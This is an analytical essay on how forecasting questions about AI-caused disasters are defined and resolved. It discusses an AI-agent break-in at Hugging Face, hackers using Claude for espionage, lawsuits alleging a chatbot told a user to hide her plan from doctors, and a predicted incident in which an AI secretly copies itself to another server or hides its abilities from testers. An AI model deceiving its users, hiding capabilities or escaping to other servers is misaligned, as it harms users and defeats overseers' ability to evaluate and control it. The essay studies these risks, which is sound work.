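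This argument may support holding OpenAI liable, but it is a bad reason to call the event a malfunction. If the rules let a user override the medical guidance and the model went along with her, the model arguably worked as designed and the design was at fault. The alleged advice to hide the plan from her doctors is much harder to explain that way, because it is difficult to imagine anyone at OpenAI intending it. The resolver's verdict could therefore depend on which parts of the conversation they consider decisive.

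#### How many deaths there could be

Other families have made similar claims. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports the family's account that police identified long AI-generated discussions of philosophy as a contributing factor in the boy's suicide. Hindustan Times also describes lawsuits over a murder-suicide in Connecticut and a shooting at Florida State University. Two people died in each incident. Including Raine, Wan and Habib, these cases involve seven deaths, though courts may decide that ChatGPT wasn't responsible for some of them.

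A claim against a chatbot company may concern its staff's conduct rather than its chatbot's. Khaleej Times reports that British Columbia is suing OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT. If the complaint is only that staff didn't call the police, the failure is human. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, the AI would be implicated only if it played a part itself, such as by encouraging the attacker or failing to flag conversations it was supposed to detect.

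Lawsuits probably give a poor estimate of the total. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, according to IBTimes UK. One additional death for every three million of those people would add up to 100 deaths. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but individual cases might not reveal it, as in the earlier calculation of chatbot deaths.

### The Tempe crash

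An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of March 18, 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The crash is much older than the other events, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has finished investigating it and published its findings in 2019.

The automated driving system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Uber had also programmed it to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms.

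A safety operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road and the driving system. It also named contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its operators.

The AI and the conventional code around it both contributed to the crash. The perception system misidentified Herzberg, but people had written the rule that delayed the braking and had failed to design the system to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The broad definition clearly includes the crash because the collision resulted from how the whole system drove, and without the perception errors the system would have had several more seconds to respond.

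The crash probably meets the strict definition too, apart from its size. Eterevsky accepts flying an aircraft as a qualifying task, and driving through a city is comparable. He also counts incidents in which people neglected checks, so the operator's distraction doesn't disqualify the crash. The crash also qualifies when the system is compared with a human driver, since the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard.

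Carlini's test gives the opposite result if "primary cause" means the party legally at fault. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors decided not to charge Uber.

The Metaculus pair would exclude the crash for a similar reason. Its standard example of negligence is failing to monitor an AI properly. This conclusion is better supported than the one about OpenAI, because investigators spent more than a year on the Tempe crash and identified the operator's inattention as its probable cause. The claims that OpenAI was negligent rest on the company's own timeline and on lawsuits that no court has decided.

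### How the verdicts compare

The verdicts in the table don't depend on the amount of harm, so "Yes" means that an event would count if it caused enough harm. The table also includes the CrowdStrike outage and the invented text in medical transcripts.

| Event | Known harm | Strict definition | Malfunction definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Stolen code and credentials, no published loss | Yes | Yes, unless OpenAI was negligent | Yes |
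| Espionage campaign | A handful of intrusions, no published loss | No or void, because people chose targets and approved attacks | No, because the AI did what its operators wanted | Yes |
| Death of Bowen Wan | One death, cause disputed | Yes, if the family's account is right | Unclear, because the design may have allowed the advice | Yes, as an allegation |
| Death of Adam Raine | One death, cause disputed | Yes, if the family's account is right | Unclear, because OpenAI blames how he used the chatbot | Yes, as an allegation |
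| Tempe crash | One death | Yes | No, because the operator wasn't watching | Yes |
| CrowdStrike outage | About $5.4 billion | No, because no learned model failed | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |
| Invented text in medical transcripts | Documented errors, no documented injury | Unclear, because the criteria exclude speech recognition | Yes, if nobody was careless | An issue until it causes harm or near harm |

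Under the strict definition, the Hugging Face break-in and the Tempe crash fail to qualify only because of the size of the harm. The same would be true of the two chatbot deaths if courts accepted the families' accounts of causation. The espionage campaign fails because of the part that people played, so it wouldn't qualify even if it had done more damage. The CrowdStrike outage caused more than enough harm but involved the wrong type of system.

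Events that miss a definition only because they did too little harm aren't all equally close to meeting it. A single car can hardly kill 100 people, so a crash like the one in Tempe could reach the threshold only if the resolver counted many crashes from one fault as a single event. Break-ins aren't limited in this way, because agents that control a widely used service could accidentally cause a failure on the scale of the CrowdStrike outage, which was expensive because computers at many companies failed together. For a forecaster, the Hugging Face break-in is therefore much stronger evidence about future disasters than its modest damage suggests.

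As of December 2026, no publicly known event that meets the strict or malfunction definition seems to have reached 100 deaths or $1 billion. Reported incidents involving rogue agents have been mild so far. Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI por dejar que sus agentes de IA* (2026) cites a lawyer who said that none of the reported episodes had led to a confirmed breach of third parties' regulated data.

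The answer under the broad definition depends on whether it includes war. Citing interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, +972 Magazine reported in April 2024 that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers reportedly often spent about 20 seconds checking a target before authorising a strike. The Israeli military disputed this account and said it didn't use AI to identify militants.

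If the magazine's account is right, strikes that relied on Lavender almost certainly killed more than 100 people in total. The OECD's definition would cover these deaths because it includes indirect harm and series of events. Eterevsky's probably would not, since the deaths came from many separate strikes that people had approved. The malfunction definition would also exclude most of them, because the military intended to attack the people the system marked. It might include someone Lavender misidentified, but only if a resolver didn't consider a 20-second check negligent.

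## Who decides, and on what evidence

A resolver who believed +972 Magazine's account of Lavender would count far more deaths than one who believed the Israeli military's denial. No definition of AI-caused harm can settle that dispute, so someone has to decide which account to accept. For that decision, question writers have relied on their own judgment, officials and journalists, expert panels, and incident databases.

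### When the author decides

Eterevsky resolves each year of his own strict question separately. He told traders on Manifold that he will void any year with at least one borderline event but no event that an AI unambiguously caused. For example, 2025 might resolve No, 2026 might be void and 2027 might resolve Yes.

Each part of the question asks about a year "or earlier", so a borderline disaster in 2026 would still be relevant to the parts for 2027 to 2030. If no clear case followed, this rule might require him to void all five parts because of that one event, and he would need a moderator to void them.

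The trader who asked Eterevsky for a percentage instead of voiding was worried that voiding would take back profits people had made. Someone who bought shares at 10% and sold at 30%, for example, would lose the gain. The only percentage Eterevsky would consider was 50%.

The choice also changes what the price means. Suppose traders see a 10% chance of a clear case this year, a 20% chance of only borderline cases and a 70% chance of neither. If borderline years are void, those years don't affect anyone's profit, so the fair price is

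$$\frac{0.10}{0.10+0.70}=12.5\%.$$

If borderline years resolve to 50%, the fair price is $0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.20 = 20\%$. The traders' beliefs about AI are the same in both cases.

Between July and late October 2025, the market's probability for the 2025 part fell from 15% to 8%. Eterevsky most likely resolved that part No, but no later copy of the question seems to be available to confirm it. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of people's forecasts, covered a prediction that a serious incident would do billions of dollars of damage or kill hundreds of people that year. It judged the prediction "likely false" and found no strong indication that such an incident had happened.

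Traders can ask the question's author to clarify a rule, but the answer is public, so another trader may profit from it first, as one user points out in a debate about void resolutions on Manifold. This gives traders a reason not to ask, so some ambiguities will stay hidden until an event exposes them.

### The "first real AI safety incident" of 2025

An author can also let someone else decide. Rob Toews, a partner at the investment firm Radical Ventures, predicted in late 2024 that the first real AI safety incident would occur in 2025. He was thinking of an AI that secretly copied itself to another server or hid its abilities from its testers, and he expected nobody to be hurt.

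Under its rules, Manifold's *The first real AI safety incident will occur* would resolve to whatever Toews said, even if the market's creator disagreed. The creator reserved the right to bet because he had no power over the outcome. The market probability was 40% at the end of October 2025.

At the end of the year, Toews marked his prediction wrong in *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions* (2025), so the market should have resolved No under its own rule. He considered the espionage campaign in which a Chinese group used Claude, but decided it didn't count because the hackers set the goals and Claude did what they wanted. In effect, he applied a malfunction definition with no minimum level of harm. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have met that definition, but it happened seven months too late.

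Traders on Manifold had objected to this arrangement. One said he would happily bet the price down to 20% if the outcome didn't depend on Toews's own assessment, because he had found many of Toews's earlier gradings questionable. For this trader, much of the price reflected uncertainty about the judge rather than about AI. Commenters also brought up a Tesla that drove itself into a truck, which would mean, if it counted as an AI safety incident, that the first one had happened years earlier.

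The same trader then wrote a stricter market, *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, and drew the opposite complaint. He wanted incidents to be directly and unambiguously attributable to AI, so that he wouldn't have to resolve on rumours. Another trader replied on Manifold that real cases are never that clear, and that people would learn more about the resolver than about AI from a market with this standard. The second trader suggested asking "Will I believe that...", or using a public repository of incidents.

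The author promised to watch the repositories but kept the final decision for himself. In May 2025, traders put the chance of a serious incident attributable to a misaligned agent at 47%, although he had said he would be especially strict about that option. They may have expected a lot of misbehaviour, or doubted he would be that strict.

### Asking who gets the blame

Metaculus administrators resolve the site's questions, and Metaculus advises against questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough to justify the work. US investigators took more than a year to establish the probable cause of the Tempe crash, so an administrator with 15 minutes has to rely on someone else's findings.

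Some questions make this explicit by asking what others will say. *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* starts from a definition of loss of life by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group. According to the criteria on Manifold, a government, regulator, court, accident investigator or major international organisation must publish a report that meets three conditions, or a major news organisation must credibly report such a finding:

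- At least 1,000 people died in one incident or a clearly linked chain of incidents.
- The use or misuse of a deployed AI system was "a primary cause".
- The source doesn't attribute the deaths solely to human error or to equipment other than AI.

The AI must also have been directly involved in operations, for instance by controlling a vehicle or giving advice that people followed. Gradual effects, such as a recommendation system that worsens mental health, count only if investigators attribute a specific number of deaths to the system.

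This wording replaces a question about causes with one about what people publish. The main benefit is that a resolver can look up the answer. For example, dschwarz and will_aldred's question was about a disaster widely attributed to an AI cyberattack. The CrowdStrike outage happened before the deadline and did more than enough damage to meet the question's threshold. But the resolver could see that hardly anybody blamed an AI attacker, without needing to understand the mismatched inputs that caused the outage. The question resolved No two weeks after it closed, and the community's forecast had been 1%.

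The drawback is that people can blame AI wrongly or fail to blame it when they should. Let $C$ mean that AI causes a sufficiently large disaster before the deadline, and $B$ that a qualifying source blames AI for one in time. Then

$$P(B)=P(C)\,P(B\mid C)+P(\neg C)\,P(B\mid \neg C).$$

Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI causes the disaster, and a 70% chance that sources say so in time if it does. If it doesn't, there is a 5% chance that they wrongly blame it for some other disaster. The forecast should then be $0.14+0.04=18\%$. This is close to the true risk of 20%, but only because the missed attributions (6%) and the false ones (4%) nearly cancel out. More than a fifth of the forecast comes from cases in which AI did not cause the disaster.

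Delay is the most predictable source of error. The Manifold question resolves No on January 1, 2036 if nobody has documented a case by then. If an AI caused a disaster in autumn 2035 and investigators took a year, the answer would be wrong. Secrecy could also cause errors, because an army is unlikely to publish evidence that its own targeting system was at fault. One trader expected AI weapons to kill more than 1,000 people within ten years. That may well be right, but newspapers might attribute the deaths to the army rather than to AI.

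The attribution rule also leaves some room for judgement. A single article is enough to satisfy it, and the criteria don't say what happens if a later investigation contradicts that article. The dispute between Amazon and the Financial Times over Kiro shows how easily such a contradiction could arise. In borderline cases, the creator or moderators decide in good faith on the balance of the evidence, so they may still have to decide whether AI caused the incident.

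I think attribution works best for disasters that will lead to a public investigation, such as an air crash, if the question allows a year or two for the report. It works poorly for military deaths or for harm spread across millions of chatbot users.

### Resolution councils

Forecasters have also proposed standing panels, called resolution councils, to answer questions that no published source will settle. In one version, at least five AI researchers from different organisations and technical fields would publicly commit to answering on a fixed date. They would meet about once a quarter and decide by majority vote, without having to give reasons. Their decisions would go into a public archive to guide later cases.

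The proposal was partly meant for counterfactual questions. For example, even if nobody bothers to build a superhuman program for the board game Othello, experts can judge whether someone could have built one with the technology of the time. Whether a disaster would have happened without an AI is a similar question.

A majority vote makes the outcome more predictable, even if the members disagree. Suppose each qualified person has a 70% chance of deciding that a borderline event counts, independently of the others. Two people would reach the same verdict 58% of the time. Two separate councils of five would do so 73% of the time, because the majority on each would usually decide that the event counts.

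The improvement is smaller if council members influence one another and disappears if opinion is evenly split. Independent members may be hard to find for AI incidents, since many of the best-qualified researchers work for the companies involved or hope to.

A council can at least interpret terms that turn out to be unclear. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a bet from 2016 about whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat. By late 2021, it was unclear what "regularly" or "restaurant" meant, so an arbiter had to clarify the terms as well as settle the bet. The clarification came too late to help anyone decide whether to take the bet. A council would be more useful if it published verdicts on invented cases when a question opened, because forecasters could then see how it reads words like "direct" before they make a forecast.

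### What a database entry proves

Manifold's question about loss of control in 2026 lists official incident databases among its resolution sources, but the AI Incident Database's editors don't claim to be neutral judges.

Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to overstate causality. Calling a system "implicated" doesn't mean it had a proven defect or its developer broke the law. Editors add words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly" to titles where appropriate, and they mustn't define the incident by a source's headline. If they can't tell whether a report describes a new event, they should keep the report and ask for editorial review instead of guessing. They use a short note to record any uncertainty that a later editor couldn't reconstruct.

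An entry about Bowen Wan's death would therefore show only that her family had made a documented allegation against ChatGPT. A resolver who treated the entry as a finding that the allegation was true would be giving it more weight than the editors did.

Some uncertainty will remain however carefully editors work. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* distinguishes facts that outsiders can't get from facts that nobody can get, and puts causation in the second group. A company may keep its logs private, or it may have lost them or never recorded the relevant events. Mandatory reporting would help only when the logs exist but are private.

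The database's Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which covered 188 incidents in 2024, explicitly represents this uncertainty, although the database's core method doesn't. The taxonomy labels each technical explanation "known" or "potential", and stores the passage from the report and the annotator's reasoning so that others can revise the label later. A resolver could accept only known causes, but that would exclude many real AI failures that nobody had investigated well.

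### Letting language models classify incidents

As incidents multiply, the people who maintain these records rely more on automation. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test of whether models can do this as consistently as people.

Two reviewers with a background in AI research independently classified 10 incidents, using only the reports. They discussed their differences and agreed on a final label for each rating. The team compared the output of eight models with those labels.

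For ratings on an ordered scale, the team measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}.$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is how often the first rater chose $i$ and the second chose $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is how often that would happen by chance. Squaring the difference makes a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 4 count nine times as much as one between 1 and 2. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

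Agreement between the two people was only 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU's AI Act, even though they had the same reports and instructions. Severity should be easier to judge than causation, so this suggests that clear instructions alone may not make resolvers agree.

Several models matched or exceeded the level of human agreement on severity with their original instructions, but four of the eight models did worse than chance on EU risk. The team asked Claude Opus 4.6 to study the models' mistakes and suggest clarifications. With five clarifications added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the level of human agreement on all five classifications tested.

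That result is weaker than it sounds because the team tested the clarifications on the same 10 incidents it used to develop them. It plans to hold back other incidents for a proper test. The comparison also favours the models, because the team measured them against labels that two people had agreed on after discussion, but measured each person against the other's first attempt.

The sample is also very small. Where each incident had one rating, changing one label moved the exact-match rate by 10 percentage points. If two raters agree on seven of 10 incidents, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate of agreement is about 35% to 93%.

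Every model did well on what the MIT AI Risk Initiative calls the causal classification, which covers the stage at which the harm arose and whether it was intentional. The classification doesn't cover whether the harm would have happened without the AI, so the pilot provides little evidence about whether a model could apply the counterfactual test.

Models can also resolve forecasting questions directly. Bosse and colleagues built a system that does so with about 95% accuracy on questions about many topics. That would be good enough for most questions, but disputed disasters are rare and unusually hard to resolve, so they could easily be among the 5% that the system gets wrong.

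### Two clauses, rewritten

Whoever resolves a question will do it more consistently if the wording leaves less to decide. Eterevsky's two vaguest requirements are that the harm be a "direct consequence" of what the AI did and that the AI be "sufficiently advanced". His separate requirement that the harm wouldn't have happened without the AI can stay. The first clause could become:

> The AI system chose the action, design or advice that led to the harm. The choice doesn't count as the AI's if a person specified it beforehand, or if records show that a person other than the victims examined that particular choice and approved it. A signature or a click is not enough to show this.

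The second could become:

> Making that choice required a model that learned from data. Copying information from one form to another, such as reading handwriting or transcribing speech, does not count as a choice, whatever model does it, but adding something that was not in the original does.

The second clause drops the word "advanced", since none of its obvious readings works, and instead sets a condition on what the model was doing. The table compares the two versions on some of the cases discussed so far, assuming that each caused enough harm to qualify.

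| Case | Original wording | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| OCR misses a decimal point in a dose | No | No |
| A transcription model adds a drug nobody mentioned | Unclear | Yes |
| An engineer signs an AI's bridge design without reading it | Probably yes | Yes |
| An engineer studies the design but misses a subtle flaw | Probably no | No |
| Hackers choose the targets and approve an AI's attacks | No or void | No |
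| A narrow targeting model fires at a school bus by itself | Unclear | Yes |

The redraft settles several unclear cases, but two resolvers could still disagree about whether an officer who spends 20 seconds on a target has "examined" it. A simple test of the wording would be to have several pairs of resolvers apply both versions to about 30 invented cases and see which version produces more agreement.

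The redraft's biggest drawback is in the fourth case. As AI designs become harder to check, some of the most worrying failures will come from designs with a record of careful human approval, and the redraft will exclude them. Eterevsky could still decide to count them, since he said only that he would hesitate over reviewed code.

The redraft also makes the answer depend on how well records are kept. If two hospitals had the same accident after the same kind of check, it might count only at the one that kept worse records. The redraft also includes narrow models, so it loses some of the original question's focus on new and powerful systems. A fatal error by a simple targeting model would resolve the question Yes, but forecasters would learn little about AI agents from it.

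Precise rules can also produce answers that don't seem sensible. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* says it is very hard to write unambiguous criteria that still match the headline question, and that Metaculus questions sometimes resolve against the fairly clear common-sense answer because of a technicality. If a large language model misread one digit on a form and a thousand patients died, most people would say that AI had caused a disaster, but both resolvers would agree under the redraft that it hadn't.

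## How the definition changes the forecast

Forecasters' probabilities for many of the questions discussed so far range from 15% to 80%. Much of that spread comes from things other than the definition of an AI-caused disaster.

The table lists the latest available forecasts. For Manifold and Metaculus, the date is that of the stored copy.

| Question | Definition | Minimum harm | Deadline | Forecast | Who answered | Date |
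|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eterevsky's question on Manifold | Strict | $1 billion, counting each death as $10 million | End of 2030 | 71% | 71 traders | October 2025 |
| Carlini's question on Manifold | AI as "primary cause" | 1,000 deaths or $1 billion within three days | 2027 | 15% | 3 traders | December 2025 |
| Smaller malfunction question on Metaculus | Malfunction | 100 deaths or $1 billion | Before 2032 | 80% | 141 forecasters | November 2025 |
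| Larger malfunction question on Metaculus | Malfunction | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | Before 2032 | 40% | 41 forecasters | November 2025 |
| Disaster series on Manifold | Malfunction | 100 deaths | Before 2040 | 78% | Traders | April 2025 |
| Loss-of-control question on Manifold | Malfunction | More than $100 million | End of 2026 | 25% | 26 traders | May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | "AI-driven", probably broad | 50 deaths or $100 billion | End of 2050 | 62%, 70% and 35% | Experts, superforecasters and the public | May and June 2026 |

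All of these forecasts predate the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, so they may understate what people now expect from AI agents.

The Forecasting Research Institute's write-up doesn't define "AI-driven". Respondents named deliberate weaponisation as one possible cause, which suggests they read the phrase broadly. The write-up also describes a separate question about a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" that kills more than 10% of the world's population. If the institute meant the two phrases to differ, "AI-driven" is the broader one.

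A few comparisons in the table isolate a single difference, or nearly so. The public and the superforecasters answered the same panel question, and the superforecasters' median was twice as high. The two Metaculus questions share a definition and a deadline, and the one with the higher threshold has half the probability, though fewer people answered it. Eterevsky's traders gave 8% for 2025, and their probability rose with each later deadline, to 25%, 45%, 54%, 62% and finally 71% for 2030.

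No two rows differ only in the definition. To measure its effect directly, someone would have to ask the same people about the same threshold and deadline under two definitions.

The smallest markets also deserve little weight. Carlini's market had three traders, who gave a 64% chance to under 100 deaths or $100 million in damage. But its expected value was 142,000 deaths or $142 billion, because a 5% chance of more than 100,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage accounted for most of that figure.

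### Moving the forecasts to the same date

The panel's answers about timing allow a comparison with Eterevsky's market at nearly the same deadline. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that a major AI-driven event, if one happens at all, comes by 2031, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% chance of such an event gives roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

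Eterevsky's traders gave a 71% chance by the end of 2030, more than four times the experts' figure, although his definition is stricter. It isn't entirely clear from the write-up whether the 25% chance assumes that an event eventually happens, but even if it doesn't, it is far below 71%.

The thresholds could explain part of this gap. An event can meet Eterevsky's minimum but not the panel's only if it kills fewer than 50 people and does less than $100 billion of damage. With each death counted as $10 million, such an event must also cause more than $500 million in financial losses. An AI-led cyberattack as costly as the CrowdStrike outage would meet these conditions. If Manifold's traders expect several attacks like that and few deadly accidents, they and the experts may not disagree much.

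The two groups probably do disagree, though. Manifold's traders choose which questions to bet on, and people who worry about AI disasters may be more likely to choose this one.

Identical probabilities can also reflect different beliefs. Traders in Eterevsky's market gave a 25% chance of a qualifying incident in 2026 or earlier, and traders in the loss-of-control market gave a 25% chance of one during 2026. The loss-of-control question requires only a tenth as much financial damage, but it excludes all misuse, and less of the year remained when its traders gave that figure.

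The survey of 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is harder to reconcile with the panel. For 18 of the 24 risks, respondents gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years, with more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as examples. If each of those 18 risks had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

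$$1-0.9^{18}\approx 85\%.$$

If the risks overlapped completely, it would be only 10%. The true figure is presumably in between, but most of that range is above the 16% the panel gave for a much smaller loss of life.

One reason is that the survey covers harm that builds up without any single event. Inequality, unemployment and environmental damage were among the risks that stayed above 10% even when respondents assumed practical measures to reduce them. Losses of $100 billion spread across an economy over five years could count as catastrophic harm in the survey, but they wouldn't count as an AI-driven event under the panel's question.

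### Subtracting and multiplying probabilities

When the LessWrong comparison of disaster questions appeared, the two Metaculus malfunction questions stood at 80% and 25%. The comparison subtracted the second forecast from the first and concluded that there was a 55% chance of a disaster of intermediate size, meaning one that kills between 100 and 1,000 people or does between $1 billion and $200 billion of damage.

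The subtraction is valid because any event that meets the larger threshold also meets the smaller one. But 55% is the chance that at least one event meets the smaller threshold and none meets the larger, so it leaves out futures with both an intermediate disaster and a huge one.

Suppose intermediate and huge disasters happen independently. The chance of no disaster at all is 20%, and the chance of no huge disaster is 75%. The chance of no intermediate disaster is then $0.20/0.75\approx 27\%$, so the chance of at least one is about 73%.

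The difference between the two forecasts also depends on the date and on whether one compares medians or averages. Around the start of 2025, copies on Metaculus showed medians of 75% and 25%, a difference of 50 percentage points. The averages on the same pages were 64.1% and 30.5%, about 34 points apart. By November 2025, the published forecasts differed by 40 points. The larger question had risen from 25% to 40% while its forecasters increased from 36 to 41, so a handful of people may have caused much of the change.

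The comparison also multiplied two Metaculus forecasts to get a 13.2% chance that AI would be responsible for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity this century. The community gave a 33% chance that some catastrophe would kill that many people, and a 40% chance that AI would be responsible if one did.

Multiplying the two probabilities would be correct for one person's beliefs, but these are medians from a group that disagreed widely. The middle half of forecasts ranged from 14% to 52% on the first question and from 15% to 75% on the second. Multiplying the low ends gives 2%, and multiplying the high ends gives 39%.

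The product is also misleading if the forecasters who expect a catastrophe also expect AI to cause it. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe and a 10% chance that AI would be the cause if one happened, and another gives 60% and 80%. Their estimates of an AI catastrophe are then 1% and 48%, which average 24.5%. Multiplying the group's average answers, 35% and 45%, gives about 16%. The panel's 16% by 2031 comes from the same kind of multiplication, so it is only a rough guide.

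Some of the markets in the comparison contradicted each other. Traders gave a 56% chance to an AI disaster that kills at least 10,000 people before 2029, but 55% to one that kills at least 1,000. These can't both be right, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. Each market had fewer than 15 traders. The one-point error is harmless, but it shows that nobody was checking the prices against each other very carefully.

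Two prediction markets on nearly the same event, AI wiping out humanity before 2030, gave probabilities of 13% and 5%. Incentives may explain part of the gap. Nobody can collect winnings after human extinction, so traders have a reason to bet on No. The market at 13% is designed to avoid this by returning everyone's stake before the deadline and letting traders keep what they earned from price changes.

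In one pair of the compared questions, the definition probably affected the forecasts. Traders gave 32% to a disaster before 2030 that causes a million deaths or $100 billion of damage, and a lower probability to one that kills 100,000 people before 2029. The first question counts misuse, while the second requires bad behaviour by the AI. But the first also counts financial damage and allows an extra year, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from misuse.

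### A model with only the definition changed

A simple model can isolate the effect of the definition. In this model, a candidate is any event that does enough damage to reach the threshold and in which an AI system played any part. Every candidate counts under the broad definition. A stricter definition adds conditions, each of which excludes some candidates.

If candidates arrive independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, and the filters keep a share $k$ of them, the chance of at least one qualifying event in $T$ years is

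$$P=1-e^{-\lambda k T}.$$

The inputs here are hypothetical. With 0.5 candidates a year, the chance of at least one in five years is $1-e^{-2.5}$, or about 92%. Suppose 60% of candidates involve a sufficiently advanced system, 70% have a close enough causal link, and 50% pass the rule on human involvement. If these filters are independent, $0.6\times0.7\times0.5=21\%$ of candidates pass all three. The rate then falls to 0.105 a year, and the chance of at least one in five years falls to about 41%.

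The world is equally dangerous in both calculations, but one forecaster says 92% and the other 41%.

A rule on human involvement that excludes every case of negligence might keep 25% of candidates, while one that excludes only deliberate harm might keep 75%. Of the three filters, only this one varies in the table.

| Share that passes the human-involvement filter | Qualifying events per year | Chance of at least one in five years |
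|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0525 | 23% |
| 50% | 0.105 | 41% |
| 75% | 0.1575 | 55% |
| 100% | 0.21 | 65% |

The effect of the definition also depends on the deadline. Over one year, the chance of an incident is 39% under the broad definition and 10% under the strict one. Over 25 years, the chances are almost 100% and 93%. Given enough time, an event will probably meet even a strict definition, so the definition matters most for questions with short deadlines or rare events.

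The same model can translate a published forecast into a stricter one. If $P$ is the probability under the broad definition, the probability under a definition that keeps a share $k$ of events is

$$P_{\text{strict}}=1-(1-P)^k.$$

If the panel's experts had a broad definition in mind, and a stricter one would exclude half the events they were thinking of, their 62% forecast would fall to about 38%. With the three filters above, it would fall to 18%. These figures only illustrate how sensitive the forecast is to the definition, since nobody knows what share of events the filters would keep.

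#### If the filters overlap

Multiplying the three shares is correct only if the filters are independent, and they probably are not. An autonomous agent is an advanced system, it often causes harm directly, and people may not review what it does, so incidents involving agents would tend to pass all three filters. If 80% of the candidates that pass the first two filters also pass the third, while the overall share that passes the third stays at 50%, the five-year chance rises from 41% to 57%.

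Passing one filter could also make a candidate less likely to pass another. Criminals may prefer the most advanced models, so their attacks would pass the filter for advanced systems but fail the one for human involvement. If only 20% of the candidates that pass the first two filters pass the third, the chance falls to 19%.

If every candidate that passes the third filter also passes the other two, the filters keep 50% of candidates and the chance is 71%. If no candidate passes all three, the chance is zero. A forecaster who knows only the three separate percentages can't rule out any chance between zero and 71%. A better approach is to classify a sample of real events and directly estimate the share that passes all three filters.

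#### If nobody knows the rate

The model also assumes a known rate of candidates. If the rate is instead equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 a year, which still averages 0.5, the five-year chance drops from 92% to 69% under the broad definition and from 41% to 36% under the strict one. Uncertainty about the rate narrows the gap between the definitions in this example because the broad chance, already 92%, can rise only slightly at the higher rate but falls a lot at the lower one.

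### Forecasting the number of incidents

In November 2025, participants in an AI forecasting hackathon used the AI Incident Database, along with a classification of its entries by type of risk, to predict how many incidents there will be each year. Their forecast covers incidents of any size, and almost all of them are far too small for the questions in the table, so it doesn't give a rate for those questions.

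The team used Poisson regression, a standard method for predicting counts, in which the expected number of incidents grows by a constant factor each year. They let the trend change in 2021, when recorded incidents began to rise faster, and gave recent years more weight. A second model divided the total among types of risk. The team then simulated many futures to get a range.

The median forecast rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, or about 45% a year. The 90% range for 2030 is roughly 1,250 to 2,500.

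The team calls this a 6- to 11-fold increase, but that is relative to 215, the total their table gives for 2024. The 2030 range is about four to eight times their 2025 median of 302.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the field, gives 362 recorded incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The forecast for 2025 was therefore about 17% too low. When the team tested the method on 2022, 2023 and 2024, it was too low each time, by 5% to 19%. They also adjusted the width of the range until it covered those same three years, so the test provides very little evidence that the range will contain the true count 90% of the time.

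The forecast by type of risk is more useful for comparing definitions. Between 2025 and 2030, the team expects incidents involving malicious actors to rise about ninefold, from 76 to 691, and failures and limitations of AI systems to rise about fivefold, from 42 to 206. These categories don't match the definitions exactly, but a count of malfunctions would probably grow more slowly than a broad count.

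Past incidents show a similar shift. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's classification of the database's entries, the share of intentionally caused incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. If this continues, a fixed percentage for human involvement, like the 50% in the model above, will become too high for a definition that excludes misuse. According to the repository, voluntary reporting biases the sample, so part of the trend may reflect what people choose to submit.

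#### More records without more harm

A forecast of recorded incidents is partly a forecast of how much work editors will do. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 148 new entries from May to July 2026, up from 108 in Atherton's roundup for November 2025 to January 2026, an apparent increase of 37% in six months.

But Atherton had noticed manipulated videos around Kosovo's election and searched local news for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo. Without them, the increase would be 23%. Some entries were also old, including one for a cryptocurrency scam dated January 2020. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred.

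Totals for past years also change because editors add old cases. Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) that its figures may differ from the latest ones in the database for this reason. Two counts of the same year can differ noticeably, as with the hackathon team's 215 for 2024 and Stanford's 233.

The collection method makes an even larger difference. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the OECD's automated monitor reached 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026. That is more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

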